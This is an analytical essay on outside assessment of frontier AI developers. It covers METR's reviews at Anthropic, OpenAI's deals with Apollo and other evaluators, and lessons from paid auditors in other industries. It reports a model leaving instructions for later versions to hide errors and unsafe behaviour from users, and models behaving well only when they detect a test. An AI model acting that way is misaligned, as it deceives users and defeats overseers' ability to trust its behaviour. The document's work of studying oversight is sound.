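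METR had good reason to say "plausible". Doubling the earlier pace is not enough to meet the threshold, because progress must also be twice as fast as Anthropic would now expect without significant AI help. METR estimated that progress in October was about twice as fast as before, with 1.3 or 3 times also believable. If the old pace was 1, the new pace is 2, and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. The new pace is about 1.7 times that, which is below the threshold. At METR's higher figure of 3, the same calculation gives a pace without AI of 1.4 and a ratio of 2.1, which meets the threshold. The ratios would change if AI supplied a different share of the increase, and the acceleration may have been smaller in July.

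Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, was less hesitant. After reading her colleagues' report, she wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold, as thezvi records. Anthropic said five days later that it had met the threshold, but it based this partly on forecasts, so its statement does not settle whether METR was right about July. Still, METR had clearly found the weak point in the August report.

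### What the public could not see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's documents, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR could also freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

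Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would have shown other developers how to go faster, increasing the risk METR was worried about. He also acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive.

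The safety argument is plausible, but it would justify hiding the best evidence whenever a company's research is going well, which is also when outsiders most need to see it. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and a reader cannot tell how much of the missing text would have helped a competitor and how much would only have embarrassed the company. METR did keep the right to tell readers what kind of evidence was missing, and it acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

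### What a process audit would have looked for

Anthropic could have satisfied ISO/IEC 42001 auditors on its method, records and approvals but still been wrong about the threshold. The auditors would have had no reason to recalculate the pace of progress from test scores.

The February report is a similar case. An auditor who sampled the survey might have caught the miscounted answer, since that is an error in a record. But the auditor could not easily have recorded a nonconformity on the grounds that the questions were too coarse or that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of a partial speed-up, unless Anthropic's own method required something better. METR did not need to cite a rule, because it was asking whether a careful reader should believe the conclusion.

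This freedom can leave the way a company is run unexamined. METR examined an argument about research automation, and had no reason to check whether staff elsewhere in the company recorded incidents or knew who was responsible for them. A badly run company can produce a well-argued risk report, and auditors are better placed to notice the poor management.

### How far Anthropic has let assessors in

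Anthropic has given assessors very different amounts of access, even for the same risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR researchers, used only the internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. An assessor who only reads a report can see where an argument is weak, for instance where four reasons might rest on the same tests, but can't rerun a test or question the person who designed it.

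METR had much deeper access for its 11-week assessment of automated research, and this changed the conclusion. Thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had barely changed apart from one jump.

Anthropic has also promised to embed evaluators inside the company, where they would have access close to an employee's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in September 2026, and the company followed it in October with an announcement, "An update on independent evaluators". Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic engaged them before that announcement, without the access it describes, and that they expect different terms in future. McCandlish also treats the 11-week assessment as separate from the embedded programme, though he cites it as an example of why evaluators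 are useful.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of what the finished or nearly finished model could do, including hacking, deception and planning laboratory work. Its agreements of 16 November 2026 with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce also cover training and OpenAI's internal use of its models.

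ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes how OpenAI divided the work. METR will carry out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, partly to help debug them. OpenAI says the assessments also support its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement the company signed in September.

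Apollo has the most precisely defined task. Six of its staff will spend four months testing four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert action against their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are specific enough to test, and there is reason to doubt at least one. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found the model leaving instructions for later versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

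The arrangements differ most in what the assessors can see and how they can publish.

| | METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | METR on automated research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Apollo at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The internal risk report | A private version of the risk report, training and computing data, scores of unreleased models, interviews | Selected models and checkpoints, code, training data, monitoring systems, approved staff |
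| Questions | Whether one section of the report holds up | Whether progress has accelerated and how much of that is due to AI; whether one section holds up | Four agreed claims about subversion |
| Company's control over publication | Veto, and redaction of any part | Redaction of any non-public information | Redaction of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
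| Assessor's recourse | METR disclosed the veto and reported that Anthropic had redacted nothing | METR may disclose redactions and whether its findings depended on them | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and which questions it could not assess |

Apollo's terms on redaction formally protect it better because they rule out the worst motive for removing something. But that motive may be hard to prove, since a damaging finding about a training method is usually also confidential. OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property. If the two disagree about what can be published, Apollo's recourse is to tell its readers about the disagreement.

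### Talking to employees

Apollo may speak to staff whom OpenAI has approved, and can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

If an engineer who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo because they believe a monitoring system missed part of a training run, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before the two can discuss it properly. Many people in that position would probably say nothing. Even if an approved colleague tells Apollo the same thing, Apollo cannot publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, explains that if OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it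 limits the conclusions. This right has some value because repeated refusals would look bad, but it does not help with problems that Apollo never hears about.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack. She argued that employees show assessors their blind spots. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Letting them talk only to approved staff would fall short of that promise, since employees don't usually face such a limit.

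OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that they have a way to get statements from the company about things they learn informally. The restrictions are therefore looser than they first appear, but the programme still falls short of Altman's promise. Thezvi agrees but welcomes the agreements, because OpenAI made them voluntarily and the four organisations are good choices.

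### Selection, money and capacity

Anthropic invited METR, and OpenAI picked its four assessors. A company could choose an outsider it expects to be sympathetic, or stop inviting one that has criticised it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews, which is a partial safeguard, but it had not requested one for the August report when Mowshowitz wrote about that report.

METR's record is the best answer to the worry about selection. In May it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic then gave it far more access, and METR went on to question the company's position on its own threshold. McCandlish said METR had complete independence to form its conclusions, and nothing in its findings suggests otherwise. This is good evidence, but only about one assessor and one company, during a period when METR judged the risk to be low. A finding that a model was too dangerous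 to use would hurt the company much more and be a harder test of the relationship.

METR is funded by donations and does not take payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It accepts access to models and free tokens, the units AI companies use to measure usage, and uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. This makes METR less dependent on the companies than a certification body that charges them fees, but its work would still be harder if they withdrew their help.

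The other assessors have ties of their own. Apollo has done joint research with OpenAI. Goodfire will use its own platform to help OpenAI debug training, and OpenAI's researchers are the primary audience for its findings. A certification body could not help a client in this way. In May, METR told Anthropic how to improve its staff surveys, and in the autumn it judged the company's new survey evidence. A field this young would learn more slowly without such advice, but an assessor who has helped to design a test may be slower to see its flaws.

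Reviewers' capacity may be the tighter limit. METR's assessment of one topic took 11 weeks, and Anthropic commits to a new risk report every three to six months. At that pace, a team would need roughly 40 to 85 percent of the time between reports to examine a single section in the same depth. METR is now working for OpenAI as well. It refuses fees, which protects its independence but also means that its budget does not automatically grow when more companies want reviews. OpenAI says it wants to work with several third parties to build up a range of expertise. Four organisations are better than one, but each has a different part of the problem and none will assess OpenAI's safety as a whole.

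### How good the measurements are

Even a well-funded assessor with full access would have to work with weak methods. METR's range for the acceleration at Anthropic includes both a modest improvement and something much more alarming. Its researchers disagreed among themselves. They saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but said they were not confident, and they changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times as they received more detail. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other tasks.

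Tests for misalignment are also hard to interpret because models may behave differently when they recognise a test, as research by Apollo and OpenAI has shown. A clean result could therefore mean that a model is well behaved, or that it behaves well only when watched. This is presumably why Apollo will look at training records and internal use as well as test results.

An assessor can reasonably argue that uncertainty is itself a finding. Before METR's assessment, the public had the company's own estimates. Afterwards, it had a range from people with no stake in the company's share price, and an explanation of why the range was wide. Certification bodies avoid this uncertainty mainly because they do not try to measure the danger. Still, a company can pick the end of METR's range it prefers, and no one can yet show scientifically that it is wrong.

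### Compared with a certificate

METR's reviews examine the danger in much more depth than a certification audit does, and unlike most audit reports they are public. But outside reviews lack a common standard. Apollo will test claims about subversion that it and OpenAI agreed on, while METR tested a threshold that Anthropic wrote. If both companies did well, a reader could not conclude that they were equally safe, or even that the assessors had looked for the same things.

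A company also cannot fail this kind of review. In May METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but rejected the evidence for it. METR had no equivalent of a major nonconformity and no certificate to withhold. Anthropic chose to revise its report, but it could have left it unchanged and put up with the criticism.

Accreditation is also missing. Accreditation bodies observe certification auditors at work, but nobody observes METR this way. This matters for the November redactions because readers who want to know whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions can ask only Anthropic, which made the redactions, or METR itself.

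## Evidence on paid auditors and industry self-regulation

ISO/IEC 42001 and the first safety frameworks both date from 2023, so there is little direct evidence on whether either makes a developer's models less dangerous. Older industries have used similar arrangements for decades, in which companies pay their own auditors and industries write their own codes of conduct. Researchers have checked the results against independent data on pollution, accidents and legal compliance.

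### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the experiment described here chose and paid a private firm to audit it. The auditors visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state regulator. The rules are strict on paper. Audit teams need relevant degrees and must renew their certification every two years. A firm may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can decertify an auditor who files false reports.

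In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) took the low price of audits as an early sign that the system was failing. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, would have cost the auditor roughly 40,000. Auditors were evidently skipping at least some of the measurements.

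Working with the regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants stayed under the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without notice.
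- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. For particulates, the smoke and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 7 per cent of these plants above the legal limit, but the re-checks found 59 per cent above it. The auditors' figures also clustered just under the limit, where a false reading would attract little attention.

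| Particulate readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit | Auditors | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut this by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants where the new terms applied, so the improvement can't be due only to audit firms that were already more honest volunteering for the experiment.

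The plants also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mainly because of cleaner waste water. This result is less secure than the one on reporting because it partly reflects a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

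Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator was likely to penalise them severely once auditors reported honestly. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10 per cent of cases where a plant was less than 50 per cent over.

The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. Auditors reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as accuracy affected their pay, but this comparison was not randomised. The reforms probably depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. The researchers tentatively put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits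 at $7,300.

The old Gujarat system relied on qualifications, limits on repeat business and the threat of losing a licence. Certification of AI management systems relies on similar protections, and the client pays the auditor, as in Gujarat. Accreditation assessors also watch certification auditors at work, a check the old Gujarat system lacked, but the auditors know they are being watched. In Gujarat, staff from engineering colleges later made unannounced visits after an auditor had taken a reading, and could show when it was wrong.

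### Accountants and credit-rating agencies

Duflo and colleagues, citing recent American history, doubt that reputation is enough to keep auditors honest without oversight. They do accept that auditors may behave better in a market with a few well-known firms, and a certification body might argue that it has more to lose than a small audit firm in Gujarat.

The best-known example is Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world when it audited the energy company Enron, to which it also sold consulting services. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen stopped auditing public companies the following year. The risk to its reputation had not deterred Andersen, even though losing that reputation destroyed its business.

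Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a body that investigates and fines auditors and decides who may audit public companies. The act also restricted the other services that auditors may sell to their clients, but companies still paid their own auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, argued for making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it.

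Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite show how this may distort ratings. Griffin and Tang compared one agency's internal surveillance team with the more business-oriented team that issued ratings. The surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

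Griffin and Tang's result suggests that the agency had the expertise to do better. If AI auditors failed for the same reason, requiring them to have more training would not fix the problem.

### Facilities certified under ISO 14001

ISO 14001 is the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages its effects on the environment, but does not limit how much the organisation may pollute. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) analysed about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations. In a later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Potoski and Prakash report that members also pollute less on average.

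They describe the standard as a club. A company that cleans up its operations alone may get little credit, because outsiders cannot easily see what it has done, but joining a club with a good name improves its reputation. This is a reasonable explanation of why a company would pay for an audit that no law requires, and it probably applies to AI developers selling to cautious corporate customers.

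Applying the result to AI calls for caution because facilities chose whether to join, and a well-run facility can get a certificate more easily than a badly run one. Researchers can adjust for such differences, but without random assignment they cannot be sure they have removed them.

The larger problem is that Potoski and Prakash measured compliance with existing laws. American factories had binding pollution limits and government inspectors, and a management system helps staff learn which rules apply and whether they are meeting them. ISO/IEC 42001 could plausibly help an AI developer meet legal deadlines and follow its own policies in the same way. But where no rule specifies how dangerous a model may be, the evidence from ISO 14001 gives little reason to expect that certification will make models safer.

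### The chemical industry's own code

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In 1989 the American industry's main trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and made participation a condition of membership. The programme's six codes contained over 100 management practices. Like a management-system standard, the codes required activities but left each company to choose its own targets. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but the codes set no amount.

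Under Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, companies assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. A board member of the industry association that ran the programme described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but had expelled none for noncompliance when King and Lenox (2000) studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

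King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register to which American factories must report their emissions of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

Companies in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, were dirtier than comparable companies outside it when it began, and they did not improve faster afterwards. In some of King and Lenox's analyses they improved more slowly, but that difference was not statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between firms, so the programme may have had no effect rather than a harmful one. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them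 look worse at the start.

Over the same decade the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. A participating company could truthfully have told the public that it belonged to Responsible Care and that the industry was getting much cleaner. The public would have needed the comparison with non-members to learn that there was no sign the programme had made its members improve faster. Progress at a single AI developer that follows a safety framework could be misread in the same way, because its models might have become safer without the framework.

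King and Lenox give a plausible explanation for the failure. The companies had joined to protect their shared reputation, which they could do by influencing public opinion as well as by cutting pollution. Membership made poor performers look like good ones, and after an accident a member could claim to have followed accepted practice. A company could therefore gain most of the benefit by adopting the programme on paper, without changing its factories. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that companies can free ride, benefiting from an industry's better reputation without contributing to it.

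The same incentives apply to a company that holds a certificate. Suppose half of all certified companies cut a risk by 20 per cent and the others only write the documents. Certified companies would have 10 per cent less risk on average, but a customer could not tell from the certificate whether a particular company had reduced its risk.

In 2005 the programme made third-party certification mandatory, which let researchers test whether outside auditors made an industry's own code more effective. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covers emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and reports no discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) uses data on 1,136 facilities over the same period. It compares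 the change in accidents at participating facilities with the change elsewhere and reports no statistically significant effect.

The accident result is weaker evidence than the emissions result, because accidents are uncommon and random variation could hide a modest improvement. Together, the two results give reason to doubt that certifying a company's safety framework would be enough to make it effective.

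Self-regulation appears to have worked better in nuclear power. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who credits the American industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer companies to oversee, and regulation limited competition between them. It also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice chose to show the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

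Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies, but they compete intensely, and Anthropic cites this competition as its reason for not committing alone to some safety measures. The comparison suggests that a public authority able to act on the findings would matter more than the quality of the code of conduct.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting publicly on safety and protecting unreleased model weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

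In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two people scored each indicator separately and initially agreed about three-quarters of the time. Vague wording in the commitments caused many of the disagreements.

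The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73, while Apple scored 13. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, for which 11 of the 16 received no points. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as both 17 and 22.9 per cent, but the company scores they report imply the lower figure.

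The highest average, 92 per cent, was for marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them, but half the companies received the points even though they made no models of that kind. Every company described what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had a way to share non-public information with the government.

Companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the rest. This is the reverse of Responsible Care, where members were dirtier than non-members. But the two studies measure different things. King and Lenox had emissions data that the law required from both members and non-members. Wang and colleagues had only what companies chose to publish, and the forum's members include the developers with the most to publish about frontier models.

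A company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would have scored zero. Companies may have good security reasons not to disclose how they protect weights, but several disclosed something, so total silence is probably unnecessary. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company did something that worked against them. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

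The scores cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, because they are not compared with scores for companies that did not sign or for the signatories before they signed. After two years of public promises, outsiders still could not check many of them, and the White House had not set up any monitoring. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments, suited to what each company does, and a public progress report after six months.

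### Independent payment and random re-checks for AI

Central payment would be the easiest of Gujarat's reforms to copy. Developers could pay into a common fund that someone other than the developer uses to hire assessors. The fee would then no longer give assessors a reason to be lenient, but they would still depend on the developer for access to models and staff.

Assigning assessors at random would be much harder, because the experiment used several dozen audit firms, whereas few organisations can do what METR did at Anthropic. Random assignment would be more practical for ISO/IEC 42001 audits, which need less specialised skill. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than one year may suit complex settings where auditors need time to learn about the client. That would fit frontier AI, although a long relationship can make an assessor less willing to criticise.

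Re-checking works when a second competent team should get nearly the same answer. Some AI tests meet this condition better than pollution measurements do, because a factory's emissions change from day to day, while a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for a second team to test in the same way. If the first team reported that safeguards blocked 99 per cent of attacks and the second found 80 per cent using the same attacks, someone would have to explain the difference.

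Larger judgements are harder to re-check. METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, so two honest and competent teams could arrive at 1.4 and 2.7. A bonus for matching the re-check would then reward assessors for guessing what their colleagues would say.

Because there are few frontier AI assessments, a second team would also need to re-examine most of the reports. If each reading had an independent 20 per cent chance of being re-checked, an auditor who falsified 20 readings would have only about a 1 per cent chance of escaping every re-check. Anthropic's schedule implies two to four risk reports a year. With the same 20 per cent chance for each report, the company would have a 41 to 64 per cent chance of going a year without a re-check.

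Dishonesty is also harder to detect when there are few cases. In Gujarat, the clustering of readings just below the limit was obvious because there were hundreds of plants. An AI developer has a similar incentive to find that its model falls just short of a capability threshold, since crossing it brings extra obligations. But any one such finding could easily be correct, and a handful of models will never show as clear a pattern.

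### Penalties and rare disasters

In both Gujarat and nuclear power, an authority that could shut down a plant backed the outside checks. An AI assessor can publish criticism, and a certification body can withdraw a certificate, which would matter to a developer whose customers require one. Neither penalty is trivial, but unlike the Gujarat regulator's penalties, neither increases with the danger. A government could impose stronger penalties if it licensed assessors and acted on their reports.

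Measurement is the condition frontier AI is least able to meet. King and Lenox measured emissions rather than accidents because accidents are too rare to show much about a company's performance. They also warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries, which lack such detailed public reporting.

Ten years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that a new form of oversight worked, and clearer evidence could come only after a disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that the oversight would halve that risk. The chance of a decade with no catastrophe would be about 37 per cent without the oversight and about 61 per cent with it.

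Researchers would have to study events that are more frequent than catastrophes and plausibly lead to them, as King and Lenox did with routine emissions. Candidates include successful attacks on a model's safeguards, unauthorised actions by models during internal use, and attempts to steal weights. If every developer had to report these events in the same way, researchers could compare companies that accept outside checks with those that do not. How well the events predict catastrophe would remain partly a matter of judgement, since a model that hides its behaviour well might produce few reportable events. Still, these reports would give outsiders more data than Wang and colleagues had.

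## What triggers a new assessment

An assessment describes a company or a model at one moment, and both keep changing afterwards. A set date, a change in the company, or measurements showing that the model has changed can trigger a new assessment. A date is easy to check and hard to dispute, but it doesn't adjust to how fast AI improves. A change in the company, such as a merger, can disrupt how it manages AI without changing its models. Measurements of a model relate most directly to the danger, but the developer is usually the one who takes and interprets them.

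Certification calls for a new assessment on set dates and when the company changes. Safety frameworks also call for one when the model changes, although the current versions define this trigger less precisely than the early ones did.

### Audit dates and changes in the company

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certification bodies, sets the three-year cycle that Dhiman describes. The certification body carries out a surveillance audit in each of the first two years. In the third year, before the certificate expires, it carries out a recertification audit, which again covers the whole management system. The first surveillance audit must take place within 12 months of the decision to certify. Surveillance audits are shorter and do not have to cover the whole system, but they always cover internal audits, complaints, the correction of earlier nonconformities and any changes.

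A special audit can take place between these dates. The company may request one to widen its certificate's scope. The certification body may also audit at short notice, or unannounced, to investigate a complaint, respond to a change or follow up a suspension. However, it relies largely on the company to tell it about changes. The company must promptly report anything that may affect whether its management system still meets the standard. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 include new owners, new key managers, new sites and major changes to processes, but not a more capable model. If a developer's latest model could, unlike earlier ones, help design a pathogen, but the company's managers, offices and procedures stayed the same, the developer could plausibly conclude that it had nothing to report.

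ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company itself to repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals, after significant changes, and when such changes are proposed. A company that plans to train a much larger model should therefore reassess its risks before training starts, which is earlier than some safety frameworks require.

The standard lets the company decide how long the interval between assessments is and which changes count as "significant". At the next audit, the auditors can ask how it made those decisions and whether it kept to them. If the company had listed new models as significant changes and then released one without a fresh assessment, the auditors could record a nonconformity. If its list left out new models, they would have to argue that the list was too weak for the management system to work, which is harder to defend.

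### How the frameworks moved from numbers to judgement

The early safety frameworks used numerical thresholds to trigger new tests. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required comprehensive testing when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo it. This meant either an improvement of "4x or more in Effective Compute" on automated tests in dangerous fields, or the accumulation of six months' worth of fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and other methods of drawing out the model's abilities. The Responsible Scaling Officer could order comprehensive testing in other cases.

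Effective compute measures an improvement in performance by how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement. Anthropic counted the other improvements in calendar time because it had no way to measure their effect.

Under the compute rule, faster progress led to earlier tests. Anthropic later defined its research threshold using an example of a normal year, in which effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, fourfold growth takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit comes first. At twice that pace, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year and fourfold in less than four months, so the compute rule requires new tests well before the six-month limit.

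Anthropic lengthened the time limit from three months because the shorter limit had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. The argument is reasonable, since a hurried test can miss an ability, but the change also let a model go twice as long between tests.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no such numbers for models. Its main trigger is the passage of time, with a risk report due every three to six months regardless of what Anthropic has released. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. Anthropic explains that AI is changing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold.

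The other two companies made a similar change. OpenAI's trial framework of December 2023 called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed in a report on its safeguards. Examples include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, smaller updates that prove unexpectedly capable, and major changes to how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. OpenAI sets no maximum time between tests of a model. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI can now improve models more often,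 "sometimes without major new training runs". A trigger based only on training computation would miss some of those improvements.

In version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", and to test any model that might represent "an exceptional increase in capabilities over previous models". According to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, an unofficial summary of the next version, assessments follow a model's first external deployment or a meaningful jump in ability.

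These broader triggers can catch changes that a compute figure would miss. But two honest people could disagree about whether one had been met, whereas a dispute over a fourfold increase would be about a measurement.

### Early-warning thresholds

An early-warning threshold is a test result, set below the capability threshold, that prompts a closer look while there is still time to prepare. The gap between the two depends on how much the model could improve before the next test.

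Anthropic's original policy required the company to test its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute, using tests that left a sixfold safety margin. A model that passed could grow fourfold before the next round and still be below the dangerous level. But Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that its tests in one field had not been explicitly designed to show this margin, and that current techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind. The company then dropped the fixed margin and asked its staff for informal forecasts.

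Version 2.2 still had an early-warning point for automated research, the ability to do "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks" without help. A model that reached it would have to be tested for the full research thresholds. OpenAI uses "indicative thresholds", scores on automated tests that it chooses in advance. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, reviews the results and can order a deeper study, such as laboratory work with human participants.

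Google DeepMind calls its trigger an "alert threshold", and Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning tests as the core of its wider risk assessments. In April 2026, version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* added Tracked Capability Levels, which are less severe than its Critical Capability Levels. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reaching one triggers a proportionate assessment once a risk becomes significant but before it becomes critical.

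In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) reviews criticism that loosely defined thresholds do not work as triggers. For example, people could reasonably disagree about what counted as "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons in OpenAI's first framework. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, proposes testing for "precursory capabilities", which are simpler skills a model must have before it can do something dangerous. For instance, a model must be able to tell when it is being tested before it can choose to behave well only during tests.

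Simpler skills should be easier to define and measure, so outsiders could more easily check whether a model had met the trigger. But a simple skill may be common, and once every new model has it, the trigger no longer helps anyone decide which model needs a closer look. To address this, Pistillo proposes using a series of skills, each closer to the danger than the last.

Some triggers come late by design. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement can be met in two ways, one of which the company itself labels a lagging indicator. Under that one, a model must produce a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustain that pace for several months. If "several" means three, about three generations of models would have appeared before the threshold was met. The other way, a research agent better than human scientists, could give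 earlier notice, but OpenAI would have to recognise that it had such an agent.

### Internal use before release

A release is a convenient trigger because everyone can see it, but it comes too late for dangers that arise while only staff are using a model.

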